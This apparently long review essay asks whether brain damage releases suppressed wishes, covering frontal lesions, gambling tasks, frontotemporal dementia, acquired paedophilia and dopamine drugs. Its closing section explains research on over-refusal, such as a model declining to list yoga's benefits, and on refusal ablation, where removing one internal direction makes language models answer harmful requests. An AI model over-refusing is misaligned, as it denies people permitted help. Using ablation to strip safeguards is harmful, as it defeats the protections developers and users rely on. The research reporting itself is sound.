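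The evidence from animals is mixed. Barack points out that recent studies found no reversal deficit in monkeys with orbitofrontal lesions. He also describes a newer theory that the orbitofrontal cortex represents the state of the task that the animal is in. An animal that treats "the left picture is rewarded" and "the right picture is rewarded" as the same situation has to relearn slowly after every switch. Applied to people, this would mean that a man tells a crude joke at a funeral because he is acting as if he were still in the pub. But monkeys with large orbitofrontal lesions did as well as healthy ones on a task that required them to keep track of an unmarked change of strategy, which is evidence against this theory too.

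### The gambling task

Antoine Bechara, Antonio Damasio and their colleagues at the University of Iowa designed a card game to capture the poor decisions of patients like EVR. The player draws 100 cards, one at a time, from any of four decks, without knowing how long the game will last. *Reanalyzing the Maia and McClelland (2004) Empirical Data* (Chiu, Huang and colleagues, 2022) lists the payments.

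| Deck | Win on every card | Losses in the first ten cards | Result after ten cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $100 | $150, $300, $200, $250 and $350 | $250 down |
| B | $100 | $1,250, on the ninth card | $250 down |
| C | $50 | $50 on five of the cards | $250 up |
| D | $50 | $250, on the tenth card | $250 up |

Suppose a player takes her first eight cards from deck B. She wins $800, compared with the $400 she would have won from deck D. The ninth card pays $100 but costs $1,250, which leaves her $350 down, and the tenth brings her to $250 down. If she had drawn from deck D instead, she would have been $450 up after nine cards and $250 up after the tenth, which pays $50 and costs $250. To do well, she must give up a deck that has paid generously, so the game includes a reversal problem.

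At first, both healthy people and patients with ventromedial damage preferred decks A and B. The healthy players gradually moved to C and D, but the patients did not. The researchers also measured skin conductance. *Decision-making and performance in the Iowa Gambling Task* (2025) reports that the patients' skin responded when they won or lost, but did not develop the response healthy players showed before drawing a card. Damasio explains this with the somatic marker hypothesis, which holds that past outcomes leave bodily feelings that later steer a person away from bad options. The Iowa team believed that these feelings guide players before they can say which decks are bad.

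The missing skin response counts against a pure loss of restraint. A player who had normal fears but couldn't restrain herself should sweat as she reaches for deck B, the bad deck, and then take the card anyway. These patients showed little sign of alarm, which suggests that the deck didn't feel bad to them.

Critics have mostly attacked the bodily part of this theory. In 2004 Maia and McClelland asked 20 healthy players much more detailed questions about the decks than Bechara had. The players knew early on which decks were good, so they may not have needed an unconscious feeling to guide them. *Learning on the IGT follows emergence of knowledge* (2013) likewise found that healthy players' choices improved once they had knowledge of the decks, and did not depend on their bodies responding differently to good and bad ones.

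The effects found in skin responses are also small. *Sweating the small stuff* (Simonovic, Stupple and colleagues, 2019) combined the results of studies on healthy players. Across 15 studies, the size of a player's skin response before drawing had a correlation of 0.22 with success in the game, which accounts for about 5 per cent of the differences in success. Across eight studies, the difference in response between good and bad decks was smaller still, with an effect size of 0.10. Simonovic and colleagues think that researchers have probably left some negative results unpublished, in which case these figures are too high.

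Chiu and colleagues raise a different problem in their reanalysis of Maia and McClelland's data. Healthy players who followed the original Iowa procedure took an average of 27 cards from deck B and only 14 from deck A, although the two decks lose the same amount. Deck B wins nine times out of ten, and many healthy people evidently like that. A patient who keeps choosing it may therefore be showing a stronger form of a common human weakness.

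This weakens the claim that patients with ventromedial damage played worse than healthy people because they lacked a bodily warning, though the finding that they played worse still stands. The game also fails to identify some patients with serious behaviour problems, such as JS, who played it normally.

### Knowing what an act means

Klüver and Bucy's monkeys had what doctors now call Klüver-Bucy syndrome, and Rouse and colleagues mention a rare human case after brain surgery. Removing only one of the two anterior temporal lobes has much milder effects. People who lose one to epilepsy surgery have slight trouble with meanings and no noticeable change in social behaviour, perhaps because the other lobe stores much of the same knowledge. Long-standing epilepsy may also have moved some of that knowledge elsewhere before the operation.

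Monkeys with orbitofrontal damage also become less afraid of predators. A monkey may approach a snake because it no longer recognises the snake or because the snake no longer matters to it, and neither explanation requires a boldness that the frontal cortex had been holding back.

Zahn, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, tested whether patients still had the knowledge that polite behaviour requires. They recruited 19 patients with features of bvFTD, semantic dementia or both, and 19 healthy people. In each task, participants saw one item and pointed to whichever of two others was more closely related to it, so guessing would be right half the time.

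For social concepts, the person might have to match "adventurous" with "courage" or "controlled". For short-term consequences, one item was punishing an employee, who might then attack you verbally or violently. For long-term consequences, one item was ignoring your employer's requests, after which your standard of living might fall or someone might attack you. A control task used meaningless figures.

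| Task | Healthy people | Patients | Patients impaired (out of 19) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meaningless figures | 91% | 93% | 1 |
| Social concepts | 90% | 66% | 16 |
| Short-term consequences | 97% | 90% | 10 |
| Long-term consequences | 87% | 75% | 9 |

The patients had different deficits. Six did significantly worse on social concepts than on long-term consequences, and one showed the opposite pattern. Five did worse on long-term than on short-term consequences, though for one of them the gap disappeared once the researchers accounted for how likely each consequence was. Among the 15 patients with suitable scans, those who had lost more tissue from the frontal pole than from the right temporal lobe tended to do relatively badly on long-term consequences.

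Zahn and colleagues conclude that patients often no longer know what behaviour is appropriate, and that doctors should be slower to say that patients cannot suppress their urges. A man who does not foresee that he could lose his job over his behaviour will look impulsive even if he could have stopped himself.

The results are good evidence that many patients have lost social knowledge, but weaker evidence that this is why they misbehave. Zahn and colleagues did not report whether the patients with the lowest scores behaved worst. Only six of the 19 patients had bvFTD without features of another syndrome, and all 18 who took a standard word-picture matching test did badly, so the group was likely to have trouble with social words as well.

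In an interview study cited by Zahn and colleagues, however, all 16 patients with bvFTD could describe the possible consequences of what they had done, but 12 were not very concerned. That looks like faulty valuation. Zahn's team replies that the interviews may have tested rules so familiar that patients can recite them, such as not running a red light. In another study, patients were more willing than healthy people to accept violations such as running a red light at two in the morning. Judging that case requires thinking about who might be hurt and who might be watching. The team's explanation is plausible for some patients, but EVR ruined himself despite passing a test on the consequences of social behaviour.

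### A stranger's child

Rouse and colleagues bring these findings together by separating knowledge, which depends on the temporal lobes, from control, which depends on the frontal lobes. In their model, control includes weighing the value of an action, adjusting to a change of situation, and withholding a response. Patients with semantic dementia mainly lose knowledge. In patients with bvFTD, control is impaired earlier and more severely, though the disease can later spread to the temporal lobes and impair knowledge too.

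A retired nursery teacher might see a crying boy in a park and hug him, even though he is a stranger and his mother is standing beside him. Any of the failures described below could produce the same hug.

| What has failed | What happens in the park | What she might say when the mother objects |
|---|---|---|
| Social knowledge | She takes him for her grandson, or no longer grasps that strangers' children are different | "But he was crying." She is puzzled |
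| Valuation | She knows he is a stranger's child and that his mother may be alarmed, but this carries no weight | She agrees that it was wrong and does it again the next day |
| Adjustment | She hugged crying children at work for thirty years and does not change her behaviour to suit the park | She agrees once someone reminds her where she is |
| Withholding a response | She knows she should not and cares about it, but her arms are round him before she can stop | She is ashamed and apologises |
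| Resistance to surroundings | The boy holds out his arms, and this sets off a hug | She says that she wanted to hug him |

Only the teacher who could not stop herself from hugging a crying child fits well with the idea that frontal damage removes the brakes on drives. Even in her case, an ordinary wish to comfort the child could explain the hug.

What she says afterwards is useful evidence but can mislead. A patient with poor language may be unable to explain herself, and one who has learned that apologies calm people down may apologise without shame. Watching her in several settings would be better. If she has lost knowledge, she should also make mistakes about objects and familiar faces. If she fails to adjust, she should treat strangers and relatives much alike. Similarly, in an experiment that Rouse and colleagues cite, patients with bvFTD were less able than healthy people to vary how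 close they stood to a stranger and to a family member.

### Where the damage lies

Brain scans link disinhibition to damage in fairly scattered places, so they don't clearly favour one explanation. In the combined group of patients studied by Santillo and colleagues, higher Hayling error scores went with thinner cortex in the right orbitofrontal region, the right insula and a right-sided area next to the hippocampus. They did not go with thinner ventromedial cortex, although bvFTD had thinned it. Santillo and colleagues suggest that the ventromedial region matters for emotional decisions and that a wider network on the right handles inhibition. With only 21 patients, though, they could easily have missed a real link. Carers' ratings of everyday behaviour did not correlate with cortical thickness anywhere, so the scan findings apply only to how well patients can avoid saying an obvious word.

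Jenkins, Heywood and colleagues (2024), in *Disinhibition in dementia related to reduced morphometric similarity of cognitive control network*, studied a much larger group, 75 patients with bvFTD and 111 with Alzheimer's-type dementia. They measured features such as thickness and folding in 360 regions of each patient's cortex and treated regions with similar features as connected. This estimates wiring indirectly, but earlier work suggests it roughly matches the real connections. They then calculated how efficiently information could pass through two networks, the salience network and a cognitive control network that supports planning, attention and other deliberate thought.

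Carers reported disinhibition in 62 of the patients with bvFTD and 27 of those with Alzheimer's-type dementia. In both diseases, the disinhibited patients had a less efficient control network. This supports the lost-brakes account more than Darby's crime network did, because that network was not one for cognitive control. But the effect was small, accounting for about 3 per cent of the variation left after other factors. A single question to the carer covered everything from hurtful remarks to acting on impulse, and the control network also helps people apply what they know. The salience network was less efficient in disinhibited patients with bvFTD but more efficient in those with Alzheimer's-type dementia.

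The scatter may partly reflect the division that Paholpak and colleagues found between breaking social boundaries and acting on impulse. A second team put 17 disinhibited patients with bvFTD in simulated everyday situations and found a similar split between a mainly socially disinhibited group and an impulsive and compulsive group.

Magrath Guimet and colleagues distinguish breaches of social boundaries from impulsivity. Their example of a breach is a man who enters the women's toilets at work to see a colleague he is attracted to, agrees when challenged that this is wrong, and does it again. They suspect that he has become insensitive to signs of punishment. Another patient keeps getting up during an interview, changing the subject and asking to leave, though nothing seems to be upsetting him. They call this impulsivity because he understands the situation but cannot keep himself on task.

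The anatomy of the split is still uncertain. Magrath Guimet and colleagues link impulsivity to the right orbitofrontal cortex when they describe Paholpak's results, but to the upper frontal regions in their conclusions. A form of frontotemporal dementia that mainly impairs speech production provides some support for a split. It affects the frontal lobes more than the temporal lobes, and when disinhibition appears, it is often mild and mostly impulsive. Semantic dementia, which starts in the temporal lobes, often brings marked disinhibition early.

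### How much is left for suppression?

The leading models still include suppression. Rouse and colleagues treat it as one part of social control, and Magrath Guimet and colleagues include networks for starting and maintaining restraint alongside those for meaning and salience. One of their examples fits a failure of suppression well. A patient sees something he wants in a shop, takes it without paying, and later says he knows it was wrong and feels guilty. If he is telling the truth, he has kept both the knowledge and the feeling but failed to act on them. But Magrath Guimet and colleagues allow that he may have failed to weigh the costs and benefits when he took it.

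Pathological laughing and crying, in which a patient bursts into laughter or tears at something that would not normally cause such a feeling, may be a purer case of release. Torregrossa, Raciti and colleagues (2023), in *Behavioral and Psychiatric Symptoms in Patients with Severe Traumatic Brain Injury*, estimate that it affects 5 to 11 per cent of patients in the first year after a traumatic brain injury. The mechanism is uncertain, but the usual explanation is that the cortex has stopped inhibiting centres in the upper brainstem that organise the movements of laughing and crying. As with the sham rage of Cannon's cats, this would release a ready-made pattern that everyone has, so a patient's crying is not necessarily a sign of hidden grief.

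Rouse and colleagues also discuss a theory that could explain much apparent disinhibition without any loss of inhibition. On this theory, the brain constantly predicts what will happen next, including the results of its own actions, and in bvFTD these predictions become vague. A woman who cannot predict that a walk will be pleasant has little reason to get out of her chair, or to keep quiet about her visitor's weight if she also fails to predict that he will be offended. The theory would therefore explain why apathy and disinhibition so often occur in the same patient, which a loss of inhibition alone cannot explain. It is still mainly a framework for thinking about the symptoms, and it would need to predict which patients become apathetic and which become rude.

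The inhibition tests also fall well short of testing the release hypothesis. A stop-signal task measures whether someone can cancel a movement within a fraction of a second, and the Hayling test measures whether they can withhold a word for a few seconds. A man who has never propositioned his neighbour in thirty years may have restrained himself every week, or the idea may never have occurred to him. Poor scores after he falls ill are equally compatible with both histories. Failed suppression probably explains some quick acts that patients regret at once. It is a weaker explanation for the calm, repeated and unembarrassed breaches of social rules more typical of bvFTD, which lost knowledge and faulty valuation explain at least as well.

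## Were the released wishes there before the damage?

If brain damage releases a wish, the patient must have had the wish before the damage. Doctors seldom have a record of what a healthy person wanted but did not do, so this is very hard to check for most disinhibited behaviour. Sexual offending against children is a partial exception, because courts and clinicians have strong reasons to ask whether the offender was attracted to children earlier in life.

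In *The Neuroanatomical Bases of Pedophilia*, Joyal (2023) searched the medical literature up to June 2021 for reports of people who had behaved sexually towards children after a brain injury or disease. He found 64 cases in 29 publications, including the schoolteacher whose tumour grew back. All but one were men, and the behaviour began at an average age of about 53.

The published reports gave some information about earlier sexual interests for 26 of the 64. Five had been attracted to children before the illness and 21 had not. This is the most direct evidence available on whether the wish came before the illness, and it suggests that in most cases the wish did not.

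However, nothing is known about the earlier interests of the other 38 patients, 24 of whom come from a single 1947 report on survivors of encephalitis lethargica, an epidemic inflammation of the brain. The share of all cases with an earlier interest could therefore be anywhere from 8 per cent, if none of the 38 had one, to 67 per cent, if all of them did. Joyal also classifies a 1999 report on head injuries inconsistently. His introduction lists it among the exceptions in which the interest came first, but his table records no earlier interest for either of its two patients. If the introduction is right, as many as seven of the 26 had an earlier interest.

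At least one of the five patients with an earlier interest had already acted on it. This 69-year-old man with probable bvFTD, who tried to kiss young children, including his granddaughters, had committed incest with his daughter before he became ill. The dementia may well have weakened his control further, but it did not reveal a wish he had always resisted.

Most of the 64 patients also did other impulsive things. A man with multiple sclerosis asked strangers explicit questions, touched women's breasts and started chain-smoking. Another man, whose tumour pressed on the orbitofrontal cortex and the hypothalamus, stole from a museum shop and did badly on the Hayling test. Joyal concludes that such patients have usually become more impulsive or more sexual in general, and that the illness has not given them a true sexual preference for children. This fits the modest claim that people restrain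 common appetites, but gives little support to the claim that each of these men had been hiding a particular wish.

### Acquired and lifelong cases

Most people who are sexually attracted to children become aware of it in adolescence and have no known brain disease. *Idiopathic and acquired pedophilia as two distinct disorders* (Scarpazza, Finos and colleagues, 2021) found differences between this lifelong form and 19 published cases that began after a neurological illness. An expert panel that voted in 2019 and 2020 agreed on most of the same differences, as reported in *Acquired Pedophilia* (Scarpazza, Costa and colleagues, 2023).

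| | Lifelong form | Acquired form |
|---|---|---|
| Usual onset | Adolescence | Adulthood, with the illness |
| Typical offence | Planned, with efforts to hide it | Unplanned, with little effort to hide it |
| Sexual interest | Mainly in children | Often unselective, sometimes with a higher sex drive |
| Brain scans | No consistent abnormality | Visible damage or disease in most cases |

If an illness had released the lifelong form, the patient should behave like other people with that form, only with less control. The unselective behaviour is the most informative difference because it points to a general change, as it did in the schoolteacher's case.

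The brain scans are less informative. The 2021 study pooled 20 imaging experiments on the lifelong form, comparing 436 people with the condition to 449 others, 97 of whom also had it but had never offended against children. No brain region differed consistently. In the acquired form, 95 per cent of the injuries fell within one network that includes the orbitofrontal cortex on both sides. But the analysis of the lifelong form tested for subtle average differences between groups, while the analysis of the acquired form began with patients whose damage was already obvious. The results would therefore contrast in much the same way whether or not the patients with acquired cases had a hidden interest before the damage.

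The definition of the acquired form is also somewhat circular. The 2021 study describes it as arising in people who had never shown such an interest, so a doctor who learns that a patient was attracted to children at 20 may diagnose the lifelong form and never publish him as an acquired case. This would make earlier interest look rarer among published cases than it is among patients.

Earlier interest may still be more common in these patients than in other men. Five of Joyal's 26 documented patients (19 per cent) had such an interest, whereas Scarpazza's team estimate that 3 to 5 per cent of men have the lifelong form. Release may therefore explain a minority of cases. The comparison is rough because it rests on only 26 patients, and doctors may be more likely to mention a patient's sexual history when it includes such an interest.

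Scarpazza's team consider the release of hidden urges less likely for another reason. All 19 patients had lost some control over their impulses, and nine also had trouble judging right from wrong or understanding other people. The researchers propose that the behaviour can arise only when a patient has both problems, though they accept that this needs more testing.

The argument has two weaknesses. Of the 13 patients whose moral and social understanding was reported, four had kept it, so the second fault does not seem to be necessary. And even if both faults were always present, they would explain only why nothing stopped the patient, not where the desire came from. It could be an old wish, a new one or an ordinary sexual drive that had become less selective.

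Costa, Ronconi and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive profiles of paedophilic behaviour*, reviewed 21 acquired cases and found poor inhibitory control in every patient and social difficulties in 62.5 per cent. The finding on inhibitory control supports the lost-brakes account less strongly than it seems to, because the expert panel treats impulsive behaviour in daily life as one of the signs that a case is acquired. If doctors follow this advice, almost every future case diagnosed as acquired will show poor control, because patients with good control will receive another diagnosis.

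### Wishes that leave no record

Someone who believes the wishes were there all along can reply that if a man had completely suppressed a wish, it would have left no trace. He would never have acted on it, and he would have had good reason not to tell his wife or doctor about it.

This reply is hard to dismiss. Suppose that all 26 of Joyal's documented patients had been attracted to children, but only one in five had ever admitted it or left evidence of it. Doctors would have recorded an earlier interest in about five of them. The published figures would be the same if only five had been attracted to children and all five had admitted it.

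People can also hold back such a wish. Costa and colleagues point out that some people who are attracted to children never go beyond fantasy, and that some seek treatment before they have done anything. According to the expert panel's paper, some patients with the acquired form have admitted to an earlier interest that they never acted on. If they are telling the truth, these patients fit the release hypothesis very well.

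But a hidden wish often leaves some evidence. People who seek treatment talk to a therapist, and others may confide in a friend or search for images. We can conclude little from a lack of such evidence in one man, but we could conclude more if doctors had looked carefully at many patients and found none. Joyal's table gives only a yes or a no for each patient, so it is unclear whether a "no" means that doctors interviewed several relatives and searched old records, or that the patient denied having had the wish when asked.

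The best evidence that a patient already had the wish would be a diary entry, a letter or a therapist's notes from before the illness, when the patient could not have attributed the wish to a diagnosis.

Frontotemporal dementia develops slowly, so even a record made years before the diagnosis may not predate the damage. *Diagnostic accuracy of research criteria for prodromal frontotemporal dementia* compares 117 people who had a mutation for the disease and were in its mild, early stage with 281 people without a mutation. Eighteen per cent of the first group already showed disinhibition, compared with 1 per cent of the second. A diary from 25 years before the diagnosis would therefore be much better evidence than one from three years before.

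The patient's own account after the illness begins is even less reliable. In *Cognition and behaviour in frontotemporal dementia with and without amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, 15 patients with bvFTD and people who knew them rated how much the patients' behaviour had changed. The median increase in disinhibition was 0 points according to the patients and 19 according to the others. A patient who has not noticed that he now insults people may also be unable to say whether he wanted to before he became ill.

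Some experts hoped that the implicit association test, which measures how quickly someone pairs one kind of item with another, might help to confirm that a patient's interest in children was recent. The panel required 75 per cent agreement for a recommendation, and this one reached only 69 per cent among specialists and 57 per cent among the journal editors they consulted. Their caution seems right, because a test given after the illness begins can at best measure what the patient wants at the time of testing.

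A better study would ask healthy people who carry a mutation for frontotemporal dementia, in confidence, which urges they feel and resist. Researchers could seal the answers and compare them years later with the behaviour of those who became ill. If patients who had reported resisting a particular urge were much more likely to act on it than those who had not, this would be strong evidence that the disease had released an existing urge. Participants might still hide their most shameful wishes, but they could probably be honest about food, anger and gambling.

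The expert panel agreed that urges people had before their illness but did not act on are scientifically interesting but should not matter in law, because courts should judge people by their behaviour. On this view, a man who felt such an urge for decades and chose not to act on it was behaving well, and the illness took that choice away.

### Urges that begin with a drug

Drugs can produce new compulsive behaviour in people whose frontal lobes are undamaged. Dopamine agonists imitate dopamine, a chemical messenger involved in movement and reward. Doctors prescribe them for Parkinson's disease and for prolactinoma, a benign tumour of the pituitary gland beneath the brain. Wang, Lu and Xun (2021), in *Pathological gambling in a patient on piribedil*, describe a 28-year-old woman with Parkinson's disease who became a compulsive gambler while taking the dopamine agonist piribedil. *Binge Eating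 and Compulsive Buying During Cabergoline Treatment for Prolactinoma* and *Cabergoline-Induced Gambling Causing Increased Adrenal Crisis Episodes* report similar changes in patients taking cabergoline, another dopamine agonist, for pituitary disorders.

The pituitary patients are more useful here than the Parkinson's patients, because Parkinson's disease itself damages the brain. *Increased prevalence of impulse control disorder symptoms in endocrine diseases* compares 132 pituitary patients who had taken dopamine agonists with 58 who never had. All answered a questionnaire about impulsive and compulsive behaviour.

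| Symptoms reported | Took dopamine agonists | Never took them |
|---|---|---|
| Any impulse control disorder | 46% | 24% |
| Compulsive sexual behaviour | 27% | 14% |
| Punding | 20% | 7% |

The questionnaire probably counts some fairly ordinary behaviour, since almost a quarter of the untreated patients reported symptoms, and the researchers did not assign the drugs at random. But other studies have had similar results. *Treatment of Prolactinoma*, a review, cites a survey in which 8 per cent of treated patients and none of the comparison group were hypersexual. Many studies in this area are small and lack a proper comparison group, according to *Increased impulsivity and higher odds of compulsive shopping among cabergoline-treated patients*, so the exact rates are uncertain.

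Punding, a preoccupation with pointless activities such as cleaning or rearranging objects, is the hardest of these symptoms to explain as the release of a wish. Very few people have a lifelong wish to rearrange objects that they hold back. The drug seems to have created or greatly strengthened the urge, and it could plausibly do the same to the urge to gamble or have sex.

A defender of release could answer that the drugs weaken restraint, so that a man who always wanted to gamble now gives in, and there is some support for this. *The role of dopamine in risk taking* reports that pathological gambling affects 1.7 to 6.1 per cent of people with Parkinson's disease, compared with 0.9 to 2.5 per cent of the public at some point in their lives. The risk is higher in patients who are impulsive, seek novelty, or have a personal or family history of drug or alcohol abuse, so what the person was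 like before matters. But a taste for novelty is very different from a hidden wish to gamble, and most people with Parkinson's disease have a reputation for being cautious and rigid.

Two of Joyal's patients are harder to explain by weakened restraint. Both were 59-year-old men with Parkinson's disease who took dopamine agonists and had no recorded earlier sexual interest in children. One began viewing child sexual abuse images and constantly sought sex, but his scan was normal and he did nothing impulsive outside his sexual life. The other, who had also had surgery on a structure deep in the brain, was similarly compulsive about sex and abused his granddaughter, but his attention and planning were excellent. In both men, sexual drive seems to have increased while general self-control remained largely intact.

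Joyal's collection also includes a man on a dopamine agonist who did have an earlier interest, so these drugs may act on an existing wish in some patients and create a new one in others. The expert panel's paper describes animal experiments that support the second possibility. Animals given a drug of this type developed sexual responses to young males, but only if they lived with young males while receiving it. They seem to have learned a new preference under the drug's influence, without any brain damage. This may not apply to people, whose sexual interests have a much longer history.

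Only one of the 64 patients in Joyal's review was a woman. Some researchers attribute this to hidden wishes, since the lifelong form is also far more common in men. They would expect more women if damage merely removed restraint from ordinary sexual drives. But the drug studies suggest another explanation. *Treatment of Prolactinoma* lists being male and having normal sex hormone levels among the risk factors for drug-induced compulsions, which include gambling and shopping as well as sex. Hormones may therefore make men more vulnerable to such changes whatever they wanted before. Families and police may also be slower to notice or report similar behaviour by a woman.

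### What relatives remember

For most patients, the only evidence about earlier life is what relatives remember. Families of people with bvFTD often tell neurologists that the patient had always been rather unsociable or unkind. Vinceti, Carbone and colleagues (2023) tested this impression in Modena, Italy, in *The association between lifelong personality and clinical phenotype in the FTD-ALS spectrum*.

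The researchers studied 27 patients with bvFTD and 13 with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), a fatal disease of the nerve cells that control movement. The two diseases share some genetic causes, but ALS patients have a reputation among doctors for being unusually nice. For each patient, a caregiver who had known them for at least 20 years completed a 240-item personality questionnaire twice, once about the patient at the time of the study and once about how they had been 20 years earlier. They also had scores from 727 Italians for comparison.

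| Trait | bvFTD, earlier | ALS, earlier | General population | bvFTD, now | ALS, now |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | 137 | 151 | 153 | 120 | 132 |
| Openness to experience | 134 | 150 | 163 | 127 | 142 |
| Agreeableness | 160 | 163 | 157 | 158 | 173 |
| Conscientiousness | 167 | 175 | 162 | 143 | 166 |

Before their illness, the patients with bvFTD had been less outgoing and less open to new experience than those with ALS. They had not been significantly less agreeable or conscientious, and they scored close to the general population on both traits. A lifelong tendency to misbehave should show most clearly in these two traits, because agreeableness covers kindness and cooperation, and conscientiousness covers self-discipline. The results are therefore evidence against the idea that people who develop bvFTD were usually rude or reckless all along.

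Van der Linden, Casaletto and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-morbid personality and personality changes*, found much the same in California. Informants reported that 28 patients with bvFTD had had personalities similar to those of 37 healthy people before the illness. Afterwards the patients became colder, more introverted and less dominant. The fall in dominance is a problem for the release hypothesis, because if people commonly suppress a drive to dominate others, losing restraint should have made the patients more domineering.

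But neither study can show what the patients had secretly wanted. The questionnaires record someone else's view of a person's usual conduct and attitudes. If a man had resisted cruel impulses for 40 years, his wife would rate him as kind and self-disciplined. The results are therefore good evidence that the patients had not always been like this, but very weak evidence that they had not always wanted to be.

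Relatives may also misremember. A wife who has spent five years apologising for her husband may recall a sharp remark at their wedding as an early sign, though she would have forgotten it if he had stayed well. This is hindsight bias, the tendency to see past events as pointing towards a known outcome. A painful present can also make the past look better than it was.

Two details in the Modena results suggest that the ratings reflect more than the patients' behaviour. Caregivers rated the ALS patients about ten points more agreeable than before they fell ill. Vinceti and colleagues interpret this as adaptation to the disease, but sympathy for a dying relative may have raised the scores. Caregivers rated the bvFTD patients only two points less agreeable than before, which is surprising because the disease often destroys empathy and manners.

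*Behavioural changes in frontotemporal dementia and their cognitive and neuroanatomical correlates* adds that caregiver strain affects such ratings. Early in the disease, the contrast with the patient's former self may also make a fairly small change look large. Vinceti and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They also note that nobody can date the start of the disease exactly, so even the ratings for 20 years earlier may not describe a healthy person.

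### "He isn't the same person"

Families of patients with frontotemporal dementia often say that the patient has become somebody else. In *Neurodegeneration and Identity* (2015), Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols asked relatives of people with frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease or ALS how much the patient still seemed like the same person. Changes in moral character, such as a loss of honesty or compassion, affected their answers most. Memory loss had no measurable effect once the researchers accounted for the other changes. Relatives perceived the greatest change in identity in patients with frontotemporal dementia and the least in those with ALS.

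Wives more often feel that the real man has gone than that they are at last seeing him, but this is weak evidence against the release hypothesis. Even if a husband's cruelty had been in him all along, his wife might not recognize it as his, because she never had access to the wishes he kept to himself. She is comparing his conduct now with his conduct before, and it has changed greatly under every explanation, including release.

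Whether people think someone is still the same person also depends on the direction of the change. In *Personal Identity and the Phineas Gage Effect* (2015), the philosopher Kevin Tobia gave people different versions of a story about a man called Phineas. In one version an accident turned him from kind to cruel, and in another it turned him from cruel to kind. People were more inclined to think he was no longer the same person when he had changed for the worse, even though the change was equally large in both versions.

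This difference probably reflects a common belief that people are good deep down, which makes kindness seem to reveal the true self and cruelty seem to hide it. Somebody with a darker view of human nature might conclude from the first story that the accident had shown what Phineas was really like. The difference cannot come from evidence about what Phineas had secretly wanted, because the story was invented and the two changes were mirror images.

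Relatives also have a lot at stake in the answer. The expert panel agreed almost unanimously that a correct diagnosis can help families who face severe stigma, because thinking of a father as sick is very different from thinking of him as a sexual predator. That difference also gives a wife or daughter a strong reason to tell the doctor that he had never shown such interest, and doctors often have to rely on her answer when they record whether the wish predated the illness.

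## What changes in a language model when its refusal direction is removed?

Researchers can copy a language model, alter the copy and give both versions the same questions, a before-and-after comparison that doctors can seldom make. Some developers also publish versions of their models from earlier stages of training.

A language model is a program that predicts text by calculating how likely each possible next word, or piece of a word, is to follow a passage. Developers first train it on an enormous amount of writing to produce a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. Given "How do I boil an egg?", a base model may answer, or it may write three more questions, as though the first came from a list of cooking questions.

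Post-training turns the base model into an assistant, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate examples of good answers. In preference training, it learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for producing good answers of its own. These stages train the model to answer ordinary requests and to refuse harmful ones with a reply such as "I can't help with that".

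### Removing one direction

A language model represents each piece of text it processes as a list of several thousand numbers. A direction is a pattern in which certain numbers in that list rise or fall together in set proportions. Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 openly available assistants in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each, they found a direction that was strongly present when the model refused. Removing this refusal direction made the models refuse far fewer harmful requests, and adding it made them refuse harmless ones. One model then declined to list three benefits of yoga, saying that yoga might be dangerous.

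A toy example shows what removing a direction does. Suppose a model's internal state is just two numbers, (5, 1), and the refusal direction is the pattern in which both numbers rise by the same amount. The state is then the sum of (3, 3), which lies entirely along the refusal direction, and (2, −2), which has no component along it. Removing the refusal direction deletes (3, 3) and leaves (2, −2).

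Another function of the model might depend on the difference between the two numbers, which is 4 both before and after removal, so that function is unaffected. But a function that depends on the first number alone now receives 2 instead of 5, and may behave differently even though it has nothing to do with refusing. The side effects of removing the direction, or refusal ablation, therefore depend on how much the rest of the model uses it. Arditi and colleagues found little effect on the models' other abilities, but later researchers tested for subtler changes.

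### Several kinds of refusal

Models decline requests for many reasons besides harm. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, compared 11 kinds of refusal in three fairly small assistants, one each from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. Some requests asked for help with crimes or for hate speech. Others were too incomplete to answer, needed abilities the model lacked, or assumed it had a body. One set was harmless but sounded dangerous.

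Each kind of refusal had its own direction. In Gemma, the similarity between two of these directions was typically 0.4 to 0.6, on a scale where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. But strengthening almost any of them made the model refuse almost everything, even harmless requests. The directions differed mainly in the style of refusal they produced. The direction for requests that assume the model has a body made it stress that it was not human, while the direction for incomplete requests made it express confusion briefly.

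Joad and colleagues conclude that all 11 kinds of refusal share a component. Removing it eliminated 70 to 87 per cent of the refusals in their test, depending on the model. Removing the direction for safety refusals left many other refusals in place, and the models still declined roughly 30 to 50 per cent of requests that were incomplete or beyond their abilities.

Joad and colleagues also report that removing the safety direction nearly eliminated refusals on safety grounds. This is hard to reconcile with their pooled test, where removing the same direction turned only 2 to 14 per cent of refusals into answers. The evidence for a shared core is therefore stronger than the evidence about what each direction does. They make no claim about much larger models.

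*A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) separates refusals for lack of knowledge from refusals on safety grounds. It reports that strengthening the direction for either kind generally made models refuse more, though the effect was much larger in Llama than in Gemma. The choice of direction also affected the reason the model gave for refusing.

A model that stops refusing outright does not always comply. In *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026), researchers removed groups of refusal-related components from one Gemma model. In one test on harmful requests, outright refusals fell from 100 to 75 per cent of replies. Another 15 per cent deflected, by changing the subject or describing the request as dangerous without saying "I cannot", and only 10 per cent neither refused nor deflected. Counting standard refusal phrases could therefore make a model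 look more compliant than it is.

### Judging harm and refusing

A model might refuse a request because it has classified the request as harmful, or the classification and the refusal might be the same thing inside the model. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) looked for a difference by examining the model's internal activity at the end of the user's request and at the end of the whole prompt, which includes some formatting after the request.

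Zhao and colleagues studied cases where the model mistakenly accepted a harmful request or refused a harmless one. At the end of a harmful request, the model's activity resembled its activity for other harmful requests, even if it went on to accept the request. By the end of the prompt, slightly later, the activity for an accepted harmful request resembled that for other accepted requests. The model therefore seems to detect harm before it selects a response. The researchers also found that retraining a model to accept harmful requests barely changed how it represented harm.

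For a more direct test, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each harmless request, asking whether it could cause harm, and the model had to answer "Certainly" or "No". They report that strengthening the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but strengthening the refusal direction usually left it at "No". They interpret this as evidence that the refusal direction produces refusals without changing the model's judgement of harm.

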